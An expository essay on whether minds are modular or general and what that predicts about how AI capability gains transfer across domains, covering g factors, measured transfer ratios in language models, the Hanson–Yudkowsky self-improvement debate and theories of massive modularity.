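# Modular or General Minds: What Cognitive Architecture Predicts About the Spread of AI Capability

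## Three meanings of "general", and how each is measured

A mind's cognitive architecture consists of its parts, what each part does and how they work together. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how specialised the parts are. Some hold that a mind is a collection of mechanisms that each handle one kind of problem, such as recognising faces or parsing sentences. Others hold that it relies heavily on one general ability, whatever the subject. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because developers often train an AI system on one kind of task and want to know how far the improvement will spread to other tasks.

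Take a language model (a neural network that produces text), and suppose its developer trains it until it is much better at mathematics. Will it also be better at law? Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, ran a small experiment of this kind. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and trained it on 40,000 maths problems. Its accuracy in maths rose by about three percentage points. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, it barely moved. A model of that size is tiny by current standards and three points is a modest gain, so the result settles little about larger systems. But even a clear improvement in law would leave open what exactly was general, because the word covers three different claims:

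- Scores correlate. Individuals (people, animals or AI models) that do well on maths tests tend to do well on law tests too.
- One mechanism serves many domains. The same process inside the mind does work on maths problems and on law problems.
- Training transfers. Getting better at maths through training makes the same individual better at law.

Any of these can hold while another fails. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives an example from sport. Results on a battery of athletic tests would correlate, and a statistician would find a "physical g factor" that matches the everyday idea of fitness, even though hearts, lungs and leg muscles are separate organs. A shared mechanism also need not make training on one task improve another. A law student and a maths student read with the same visual system, but a year of contract law doesn't change that system. Nor does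 a shared mechanism have to produce correlations, because these come from differences between individuals. A mechanism that works equally well in everyone produces none, however much the tasks depend on it.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical regularity in test scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes the regularity. Neither measures what training does. Much of the argument over general intelligence, in people and now in AI, is about whether evidence for psychometric g is also evidence for psychological g.

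### Modules, domains and transfer

A module is a mechanism specialised for one kind of problem, which can change or fail largely on its own. Theorists use the word in several stricter and looser ways. *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) traces these uses to an older dispute about mental "faculties". On the ancient view, a person has one faculty of judgement and uses it on mathematics, politics and music alike. Around 1800, Franz Joseph Gall instead proposed separate faculties for music and mathematics. Both views divide the mind into parts, so we can't tell much about how general a mind is by counting its parts, since memory and judgement could be separate mechanisms and each still serve every subject.

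The most direct evidence for a module is selective damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) calls a system dissociable if damage can disable it with little or no effect on other systems. Its example is prosopagnosia, in which people lose the ability to recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal. If one injury impaired face recognition, arithmetic and grammar together, that would suggest they share a mechanism. Researchers can deliberately damage an AI network in the same way, by switching off chosen parts and retesting it.

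A domain is a family of tasks that call on similar knowledge and skills, such as mathematics, coding or law. Researchers partly choose where one domain stops and the next begins. Hu and colleagues divide tasks into mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers law, medicine and finance. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) uses six domains, including "simulation", which covers tasks such as predicting a program's output without running it. If training on programming problems improves that skill, the gain counts as spreading to a new domain only if the task is classed separately from code.

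Hu and colleagues tried to measure how far apart their domains are. They had one AI model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, checking and so on. They then compared the domains' mixes of steps using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Maths and code were closest (0.18), followed by maths and knowledge-intensive reasoning (0.29), then code and knowledge-intensive reasoning (0.69). These distances are better than intuition alone, but they describe how one model solved the tasks, and two tasks can have the same mix of steps and need completely different knowledge.

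Transfer is a change in performance in one domain, for better or worse, caused by training in another. Near transfer reaches similar tasks and far transfer reaches dissimilar ones, so maths to code is presumably nearer than maths to law. Spread is a broader term for capability rising in further domains after a gain in one, whatever the cause. The cause may be transfer, or it may be domain-by-domain training, where the developer also builds data, tasks and feedback for law. Someone who sees only the finished model's scores can't tell which happened.

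The difference matters most for self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. That work draws heavily on programming and mathematics. Whether an AI system that gets better at it also gets better at law or at persuading people depends on how much the improvement transfers and how much separate training those other domains need.

### How developers train a language model

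Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The same network processes court judgments, proofs and recipes. Developers sometimes extend this stage with text from a single subject. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) lists continued pretraining on mathematical text as one of five common ways to make a model better at maths.

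Post-training is the more targeted training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions and good answers, and the algorithm adjusts the network to reproduce those answers word by word. People or a stronger model can write the answers. For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had a larger model work through maths problems and kept only the solutions that reached the correct result.

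In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own attempts instead of copying someone else's. A program scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Hu and colleagues scored a maths attempt 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and scored code 1 if it passed every test. The developer needs a way to check results but doesn't need worked solutions. Huan and colleagues trained the same base model with each method on the same maths problems, and the method made a large difference to performance in other domains.

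### Correlation and the first component

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group of individuals, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, plotting the scores on one test against the scores on the other gives a straight rising line. At 0, individuals who score high on one test don't tend to score either high or low on the other. Statisticians compute r by converting each score to the number of standard deviations (a measure of the group's typical spread) it lies above or below the group's average, multiplying each individual's two converted scores, and averaging the products.

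Many tests produce many correlations, which researchers want to summarise. Suppose a hundred people take five tests, and a statistician has to replace each person's five scores with one weighted total. The first principal component is the weighted total that preserves as much as possible of the differences between people. Its share of variance is the fraction of those differences it preserves, measured by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Psychologists usually report this component, or a close statistical relative of it, as the general factor, or g. Charles Spearman introduced g in 1904 to summarise his finding that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively.

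The share is easy to work out when every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r. Restated in standard units, each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is K. No test deserves more weight than another, so all get the same weight, 1/√K. (The squared weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights alone would inflate the result.) The variance of the weighted total then has two ingredients. Each of the K tests contributes 1/K, which makes 1 altogether. Each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different tests contributes r/K, which makes (K − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance gives

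share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For five tests that all correlate at 0.5, that is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 3/5, or 60%.

The share is as high as 60% with only moderate correlations partly because five completely unrelated tests would still give 20%, since each test is a fifth of the total. The share also depends on the number of tests. At the same correlation of 0.5, two tests give 75% and ten give 55%, and the share falls towards 50% as more are added.

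The choice of tests also affects r. Five vocabulary tests would correlate strongly and give a very large first component, while a battery of vocabulary, drawing and mental rotation tests would give a smaller one, even if the same people took both. For AI models, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.56 in a study by Burnell and colleagues and 0.73 in one by Ilić and Gignac. With ten equally correlated tests, the first component would account for 60% of the variance at the lower correlation and 76% at the higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten tests on 156 models and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

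The choice of individuals can matter even more. In a school with pupils of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better, but within one class the correlation mostly disappears. Krakauer points out a similar problem with AI models: early ones are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which raises every correlation in a set that mixes them. He also applied the same four tests, covering general knowledge, maths and programming, to models from different periods. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the mean correlation was 0.90 and the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. The figures were 0.73 and 80% for seven models released over the following six months, and 0.43 and 64% for four released after that. (The formula gives 57% for a correlation of 0.43, but using the average gives a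 minimum when the correlations are unequal.) Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but the example shows how much the first component's share can change while the tests stay the same.

Published shares can also be hard to compare because they may have different denominators. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives two figures for the same data. The first component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance, while the first factor in a different kind of analysis accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, which is only the variance that the tests share. It isn't always clear which denominator a headline figure uses.

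### Correlated scores, separate gains

All of this concerns differences between individuals, and a large general factor is weak grounds for predicting that whatever improves one ability will improve the rest. The WISC, an intelligence test for children, has ten subtests, and children who do well on one tend to do well on all of them. But James Flynn reported in *What Is Intelligence?* (2007) that between 1947 and 2002, American scores rose by 24 IQ points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, and by only 2 points on Arithmetic.

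Flynn's *Solving the IQ Puzzle* compares mental skills with athletic ones. People who sprint well also tend to jump well, but if a generation takes up sprinting and finds the high jump boring, its sprint times will improve and its jumps will not. Flynn argues that something similar happened to children's thinking. If you had asked a boy in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common, he would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern child says that both are mammals, which is the answer that earns credit on an IQ test.

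The psychologist Linda Gottfredson objected in *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that Flynn argues mostly by analogy, usually from sport. That seems a fair complaint about his explanation, but it has less force against the gains themselves, which are test results. The gains still aren't a controlled test of transfer, because nobody trained a generation in Similarities and held everything else fixed.

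Even without training, the pattern between people can differ from the pattern within one person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave 101 young adults nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about 100 days. The general factor was much weaker in one person's variation over time than in the differences between people. The researchers also used the correlations found between people to predict a person's good and bad days on one task from the other eight. After they removed long-term trends such as practice effects, the predictions for almost all the tasks were no better than guessing the person's own average every day.

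### The transfer ratio

Testing the transfer claim means training an individual in one domain and measuring it in another, before and after. A simple summary is the transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = gain in the untrained domain / gain in the trained domain

A ratio of 1 means that the score in the untrained domain rose by as many points as the score in the trained one, 0 means that it didn't change, and a negative ratio means that it fell while the trained domain's score rose. The ratio between maths and law should be close to 0 if separate modules handle them, and clearly positive if one mechanism handles both and the training improved that mechanism. A ratio near 0 doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, though, because the training may have added maths knowledge without improving the mechanism.

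Here are the ratios from maths to law for three models that Hu and colleagues tested. All three began as the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and went through reinforcement learning on maths only. Other groups trained two of them, DeepScaleR and STILL-3.

| Training run | Gain in maths (points) | Gain on LegalBench (points) | Transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues' own | 3.1 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
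| DeepScaleR | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| STILL-3 | 4.3 | −2.8 | −0.65 |

These gains are so small that a point or two of noise changes the ratio a lot, so the spread from −0.65 to 0.20 is probably weak evidence. The ratio can also look good when both scores fall. Open-RS3, a fourth maths-only run from the same starting model, lost 0.6 points in maths and 0.2 in law, which gives a ratio of 0.34.

The choice of tests matters here, as it does for correlations. After Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths by reinforcement learning, its average rose by 26.2 points on four maths tests and by 20.8 points on four tests of other reasoning, a ratio of 0.80. Most of the second gain came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without ACPBench, the ratio is about 0.36. Versions trained by supervised fine-tuning also rose to almost 70 on that test.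 Such a large gain under every training method may mean that the untrained model could already do some of the planning but did not give its answers in the expected form.

Huan and colleagues' version, the Transferability Index, uses relative gains. They divide each test's gain by the starting score before averaging, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts as much as one from 50 to 100. This gives extra weight to tests on which the model started with a low score. Small denominators are also still a problem. One of their fine-tuned models gained less than five points in maths, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5%.

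## Theoretical arguments about architecture and self-improvement

The argument over how far a gain in AI research would spread is much older than these measurements. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It is now commonly called recursive self-improvement, a term *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses both for an AI system that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system.

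Good assumed a machine that already beats people at everything, and inferred from this that it would also be better at designing machines. Many forecasters now argue in the opposite direction. They expect AI systems to become very good at AI research, and therefore soon to be very good at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls this inference natural but rejects it, arguing that automating research and development isn't enough to produce superintelligence across all domains.

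The inference holds only if gains in AI research can spread to fields such as law, medicine or persuasion. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI on a shared blog in 2008 and kept returning to the subject. They disagreed about whether the structure of minds allows gains to spread in this way.

### Hanson's argument from many modules

Hanson is an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. He gave a clear version of his argument in 2014, in response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It goes roughly like this:

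1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over a great many tasks.
2. Most mental tasks need many modules working together.
3. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks therefore probably needs thousands of good modules, and so does a system that innovates well across that range.
4. To become a much better innovator across the range, a project has to produce much better versions of all those modules.
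5. That is more innovation than one project can manage, even one as big as those that built nuclear weapons and rockets. Meanwhile the rest of the world is improving its own modules and selling the results.
6. So it isn't plausible that a single project will go, within weeks, from weaker than one person to stronger than the rest of the world.

The first premise does not rule out a single place to improve intelligence. A school's average mark is only an average, yet mending the heating might raise every mark in it. The argument therefore depends on the second and third premises. Hanson supported them partly from the brain, which he described as full of specialised modules that evolution had refined. He added that such modules could vary independently and still produce a general factor in test scores. He also drew on his experience of software. He had never seen the choice between reasonable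 overall designs make a huge difference, and he thought that getting many details right mattered far more for most big systems.

Hanson makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that getting better at many tasks means improving many separate things. The second is about one project's lead over everyone else. If the first claim is false and a single improvement makes an AI system better at everything, nobody leads if the discoverers publish it, because every laboratory gets the benefit. If the first claim is true, a laboratory that secretly automates the work of building modules could still pull ahead in thousands of domains at once.

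Hanson's case for the claim about leads rests mostly on the value of sharing innovations. A firm can profit from keeping an innovation secret, but a country that stopped exchanging innovations with others would do itself great harm. He thinks an AI system with abilities as broad as a whole economy's would be more like the country than the firm. This may well be right, but the argument is about trade and secrecy and would apply to a mind with any architecture. How far a gain in AI research reaches other domains depends on whether the breadth claim is true.

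### Yudkowsky's argument from returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence differently, as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation means steering events towards outcomes the system prefers. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do this only in chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky warns that any definition he gives is part of his own theory, so the breadth in this one isn't evidence that real systems will be broad.

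Yudkowsky's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system uses some of its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms, which gives it more or better thinking to use on the next improvement. He compares this with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, which was enough to double the neutrons every two minutes.

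The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If the first round is worth 1 and each later round is worth k times the one before, then with k = 0.5 the rounds are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never passes 2. With k = 1.1, the tenth round is worth about 2.4 and the rounds keep growing. Yudkowsky calls the first outcome a "fizzle". He calls growth with k only slightly above 1, as in the world economy, "combustion", and attributes roughly this view to Hanson. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1, with short gaps between rounds.

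Much of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. As far as we can tell from the fossil record, each successive improvement did not take evolution ten times as long as the last. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a more efficient algorithm would have let evolution shrink the brain to save energy, but the brain grew instead. Evolution also could not use smarter apes to design the next generation, whereas an AI developer can use AI systems this way.

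The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that human intelligence relies on a general mechanism. People program computers with brains that evolved for tasks such as making bows and arrows, to use Yudkowsky's example. The changes that separated humans from chimpanzees must therefore have helped with far more than the tasks that evolution selected for.

Hanson interpreted the same history differently. He thought human modules differed only slightly from those of other primates, but enough to let people pass on what they learned. Culture then accumulated skills over many generations, a gain that a species could make only once. Yudkowsky sets out this objection at length and replies that humans may be barely past the threshold for passing on skills. People do so slowly, by talking and writing, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills to one another.

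The comparison can't settle which of them is right, because individual ability, language and population all changed together. Yudkowsky accepts that the more credit we give to one of these factors, the less we can give to the others. The comparison does show that one kind of brain can acquire skills in domains evolution never prepared it for, but not that acquiring one such skill improves the rest. For example, a physicist still has to study law to practise it.

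The argument from returns has a similar gap. The quantity k measures how much improvement each round produces, but not which domains it reaches. A system could have k well above 1 for AI research, and become extraordinarily good at it, while its knowledge of contract law did not improve.

### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the two men disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that played the board game Go. Its predecessor had learned partly from expert games, and used one network to choose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it played better than any person.

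Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson over "foom", his word for a sudden, local intelligence explosion. As he understood Hanson, AI could not improve quickly in many domains at once because each domain needs its own accumulated knowledge and components from many different companies. But DeepMind alone had built a better Go player by discarding centuries of human knowledge of the game, with a simpler design than before and no recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

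Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) often makes better predictions. He considered AlphaGo Zero's method another such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and their main difficulty is managing that complexity.

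Hanson seems to have the stronger argument about transfer. AlphaGo Zero played only Go. DeepMind's method was general enough that it could in principle learn other two-player games with no hidden information, but each game would need its own training run. There was no sign that training a system for one game improved a system for another.

But this is still a problem for Hanson's third and fourth premises. If one method can build many specialists, a project that needs thousands of them may not need thousands of separate bodies of expertise. How far this holds depends on the domain. Most domains lack Go's exact rules and definite results. Even DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a computer game with hidden information, needed data from human games to get started.

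*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, searched some 700 pages of the debate for predictions that could now be checked and concluded that Hanson had done a little better. In one of the clearer cases, Yudkowsky had expected AI designs to stay so different that an improvement to one would be of little use to the others. Instead, most developers adopted the same network design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, text and images.

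The retrospective counts this for Hanson, which seems right on the question of one project's lead. It fits his view less well on breadth, because one improvement raised performance in several domains at once. Language models also fit his view poorly, because developers trained one network on a huge range of text rather than building thousands of modules one at a time and assembling them. Training may have formed many modules inside the network, but they came from one process. On the other hand, the text contained a large share of what people have written down, so the accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without turned out to matter a great deal. Yudkowsky has since said that events went even further in his direction than he had argued, but the retrospective found no place in the debate where he clearly predicted that simple designs would generalise so widely.

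### Compact and ensemble intelligence

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out two hypotheses closely related to the breadth dispute. Under the compact hypothesis, there are efficient methods that work on most real-world problems and are not combinations of narrower ones, so improving such a method raises performance in every domain. Under the ensemble hypothesis, no such method exists, or none is efficient enough to be useful, so a general intelligence works by choosing, creating and combining many narrow methods. The essay treats the two as ends of a spectrum and leans towards the ensemble end, mainly because the human brain seems closer to it.

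The essay also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem. Every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method can be good in general only if the problems have some structure in common. Real problems obviously have some, but the essay suggests that it probably isn't enough to escape the theorem altogether. A commenter pointed out that structure doesn't always favour a single method. A flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow peaks has a lot of structure to exploit, but you would still have to find the peaks one at a time.

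The essay's main conclusion is that takeoff, the rise of AI systems from roughly human ability to far beyond it, should be much slower if the ensemble hypothesis is true. The reasoning is that learning to predict well in one domain doesn't help in others, and that within each domain, each improvement is worth much less than the one before. An AI system therefore has no source of large returns, and investors may not even think a strongly superhuman one is worth paying for.

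Suppose there are ten domains and that successive units of training in a domain raise performance by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. An ensemble intelligence needs ten units of training for each round, one per domain, and its performance never gets past 2 in any of them. A compact intelligence with the same diminishing returns needs only one unit per round, but it has the same limit. In this example, the ensemble hypothesis means that progress takes ten times as much training, but the ceiling comes entirely from diminishing returns. The essay derives those returns for a special case, where accurate predictions earn money as good bets do. It acknowledges that returns may not diminish elsewhere, and that in winner-take-all contests a little more accuracy could be worth much more.

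Even if learning ten domains costs ten times as much as learning one, it needn't take ten times as long. One commenter asked why an AI system couldn't learn all the domains, given that it can run many copies of itself in parallel. This seems a good objection, because a person has to study law and medicine one after the other, but a developer with enough computers can train ten specialists at once.

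Another commenter distinguished an intelligence with a fixed set of specialists from one that can make new specialists as needed. If the adaptable kind gets better at making specialists, it should get better at whatever it has yet to learn. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was always meant to describe the adaptable kind, and that improving its ability to make specialists mostly lets it learn new domains faster and doesn't raise its accuracy in domains it already knows. But learning new domains faster is still a way for capability to spread quickly, and an intelligence that got better at making specialists could presumably rebuild its old ones too. The ensemble hypothesis therefore implies a slow takeoff only if we also assume that specialists will continue to take a lot of resources to make.

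### The cost of raising every domain

So a gain in AI research ability could lead to a gain in legal ability, either through transfer or because the AI system does the training itself, one domain at a time. For law, it could collect legal texts, write practice cases, work out how to mark the answers, and train a model on the resulting material.

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the two routes trade off. It has ten domains, and one unit of training raises performance by 1 in its own domain and by t, the transfer ratio, in each of the other nine. The question is how many units it takes to raise performance by 1 in all ten domains.

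If every domain gets x units of training, each domain gains x from its own training and 9tx from the training in the other nine. Setting x + 9tx equal to 1 gives x = 1/(1 + 9t), so the ten domains together need

cost = 10 / (1 + 9t)

No uneven split is cheaper, because each unit adds 1 + 9t points in total and the domains need 10 points between them. Now suppose that AI systems become good enough at AI research to make training ten times cheaper in every domain. The costs, in units at the old price, are:

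| Transfer ratio t | Cost at the old price | Cost when training is ten times cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

If training becomes ten times more efficient, a system with no transfer needs 1 unit of training resources instead of 10, slightly less than the 1.2 units that a system with a transfer ratio of 0.8 needs without that improvement. Abilities can therefore spread quickly in a modular system if it can build new specialists with few resources. Architecture still matters because, at any given level of training efficiency, the system with t = 0 needs about eight times the resources of the one with t = 0.8. But if we know only that a system is modular, we can't tell whether its abilities will spread quickly or slowly.

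The values 0.2 and 0.8 are realistic, since they match the ratios for DeepScaleR and for Huan and colleagues' model. Giving every pair of domains the same ratio is much less realistic, since maths is presumably closer to code than to law.

The number of domains also matters, and Hanson's argument was about thousands of modules. For n domains the formula becomes n / (1 + (n − 1)t). With a thousand domains and no transfer, the cost is 1,000 units, and tenfold cheaper training only reduces it to 100. With a transfer ratio of 0.2, the cost is about 5 units at the old price, and it stays below 5 however many domains there are. Even modest transfer therefore greatly reduces the cost when there are many domains, and the price of training would have to fall much more than tenfold for a wholly modular system to match that.

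Hanson would probably also object to the assumption that training gets cheaper everywhere. In 2014 he wrote that a project that wanted to be much better at learning would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is in effect the breadth claim applied to building specialists. Suppose training becomes ten times cheaper in five of the ten domains and no cheaper in the other five. With no transfer, raising all ten then costs 5.5 units, 5 of them for the unimproved domains, instead of the 1 unit it would cost if training were ten times cheaper in every domain. So even the second route needs something general, but this can be the method of building specialists, and the specialists themselves can be entirely separate.

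*Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, describes three pictures of how AI enters a new line of work such as industrial design. In the first, people do the research and engineering that adapt AI to the work, and in the second, AI systems do it. Byrnes holds the third, more radical view, in which nobody has to adapt the AI. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design works out how. He expects some future AI to be like this, because he thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack.

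This is closer to having specialists that each need very little training than to high transfer. Byrnes's own example is a person who learns to pilot an unfamiliar robot remotely and improves rapidly within a few hours. The person still has to practise, and that practice probably won't make them better at industrial design. In the model, t can stay near 0 as long as the amount of training required is also near 0.

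### What keeps specialists expensive

AI systems that do research can reduce the resources needed to raise capability in each domain only by the share that goes to research. Suppose each domain originally takes 1 unit, half of which goes to other things. Even if AI systems reduce the research share to zero, raising capability in ten domains with no transfer between them will still take 5 units.

Training a new specialist also depends on feedback. A program can mark maths answers and code, but nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a legal strategy was wise or a history of the French Revolution is fair. An AI system can mark such work, but if its judgement in the domain is poor, training will teach the specialist to satisfy that poor judgement.

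Self-improvement through data has similar limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists three ways for AI systems to improve their successors: writing better code and designs, improving through data, and dividing work among many specialised systems. Improvement through data can go very far when a system can generate its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did. But a system can't learn by reasoning alone what is in a company's private files, or how a new drug affects patients with kidney disease. Someone has to obtain the files or run the trial, and a trial may need to follow patients for a year.

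A shortage of compute, the processing power that AI systems run on, can slow AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether researchers and compute can substitute for each other. If they can, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers can make do with the computers it has. Sceptics think the two are complements, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments, and extra ideas would have to wait for compute. Ideas also get harder to find, so AI systems have to improve faster than the difficulty rises. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists the increasing cost of validation as another possible constraint, and leaves open whether advances in AI research will lead to broader capability.

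AI research may also be too varied for one narrow skill to speed all of it up. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interviewee described current models as "spiky", meaning excellent in some domains, such as mathematics, and much weaker in others, such as creative writing. The study also reports the view that rapid acceleration would be more likely if models were more evenly capable, because they could then improve themselves without getting stuck where they lacked competence. A system that writes superb code but chooses experiments badly might get stuck in this way. Its developers would then have to train it to choose experiments well, which is slow if each lesson depends on the result of a large training run.

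## The case for a mind made of modules, and the case against

Hanson's argument about breadth relied partly on the claim that the brain is full of specialised modules. Hardly anyone denies that it has some, but researchers disagree about whether people also reason with modules and whether evolution or learning builds them.

### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed nine features that modules tend to have. A module handles a narrow range of inputs, works fast, and operates whether or not the person wants it to. It has its own brain circuitry, develops on a regular schedule in childhood, and breaks down in characteristic ways. Its outputs are fairly simple, and the person can't observe the steps that lead to them. Fodor considered the ninth feature, informational encapsulation, the most important. It means that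 a module can't use knowledge from elsewhere in the person's mind while it is working.

The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system doesn't use your knowledge that they are equal.

Fodor thought that perception and language are modular and that reasoning isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that when people decide what to believe, anything they know could turn out to matter. Botany could bear on astronomy, for example, if someone found the connection. People also judge an idea by how well it fits with everything else they believe. An encapsulated system couldn't draw on everything a person knows and believes, so reasoning isn't the work of a module in Fodor's sense.

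Even the claim that perception is modular is open to dispute. If a single flash comes with two beeps, people often report seeing two flashes, so what they hear affects what they see. But on Fodor's view, the abilities that matter most for maths, law or research are largely non-modular anyway.

### From perception to reasoning

In the 1990s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that the mind has hundreds or thousands of modules and that people reason with them too. This view is called massive modularity, and its supporters disagree about how much of the mind is modular. Sperber described his own proposal as "extremist" in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001). Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, defends the view that the mind is "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

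As theorists proposed more modules, they weakened the definition of a module. Carruthers wrote in 2006 that massive modularity would not be remotely plausible if "module" meant Fodor's kind. He dropped encapsulation in Fodor's strict sense and most of the other features. According to the encyclopedia, he kept two: damage can disable one module without disabling the others, and other systems can't monitor a module's internal workings. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) requires only that a mechanism be specialised for some function.

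That last definition makes massive modularity much easier to defend but removes most of the theory's implications for transfer, since even a memory system that serves every subject would count as a module.

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that the debate rests on a confusion between levels of analysis. We can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste or by its molecules, but it would be a mistake to look for the taste in a drawing of a molecule. In the same way, we can describe a mind as a person who sees, believes and decides, or as a set of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. Fodor's encapsulated modules are closed off from what the person knows, which makes sense only if all that knowledge comes together somewhere. A description of mechanisms includes no such place, because every mechanism takes only some inputs. On this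 account, evolutionary psychologists were describing mechanisms all along, so the two sides were never disagreeing about the same thing.

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that most supporters of massive modularity have claimed more than functional specialisation. They also say that modules are domain-specific, which many of their opponents deny. Egeland seems right that this leaves a real question, because whether one mechanism works on both maths and law doesn't depend on what "module" means.

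### Three arguments for massive modularity

The best-known argument comes from Cosmides and Tooby, and has three premises:

1. The human mind is a product of natural selection.
2. Our ancestors faced certain problems over and over again, such as finding food and choosing mates.
3. Specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones.

Natural selection would therefore have favoured a mind made of specialised mechanisms. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby compare minds to toolboxes, where saws are bad at turning screws and screwdrivers are bad at cutting planks. They also imagine an engineer who builds a woman with only one set of standards, those for choosing food, so that she might pick a goat's cheese pizza as her mate.

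The encyclopedia reports an objection from the philosopher Richard Samuels, who asks why the mind couldn't instead have a few general devices and a library of specialised programs. The pizza example shows that a mind needs different standards of success for food and for mates, and Cosmides and Tooby are probably right that experience alone can't supply all of them. But the example doesn't rule out Samuels's alternative, because one learning mechanism could work towards many standards, just as one training method can serve for both maths and code if the developer supplies a way to mark each.

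Their second argument is that a general problem-solver has too many possibilities to consider. If a plan has ten steps, with ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible plans. If knowledge of the domain rules out all but two options at each step, only 1,024 plans are left. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that a system with no built-in knowledge of a domain will be overwhelmed by possibilities before it makes any progress, and that general methods can be broad only by being bad at everything.

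Carruthers makes the related argument that, because every mental process has to finish in a reasonable time, each one must be cut off from at least some of the information in the rest of the mind. The standard objection is that a process can have access to all of that information and use only some of it, just as a person with access to a library of a million books can read three. Even if each process is cut off from some information, the mind need not consist of modules.

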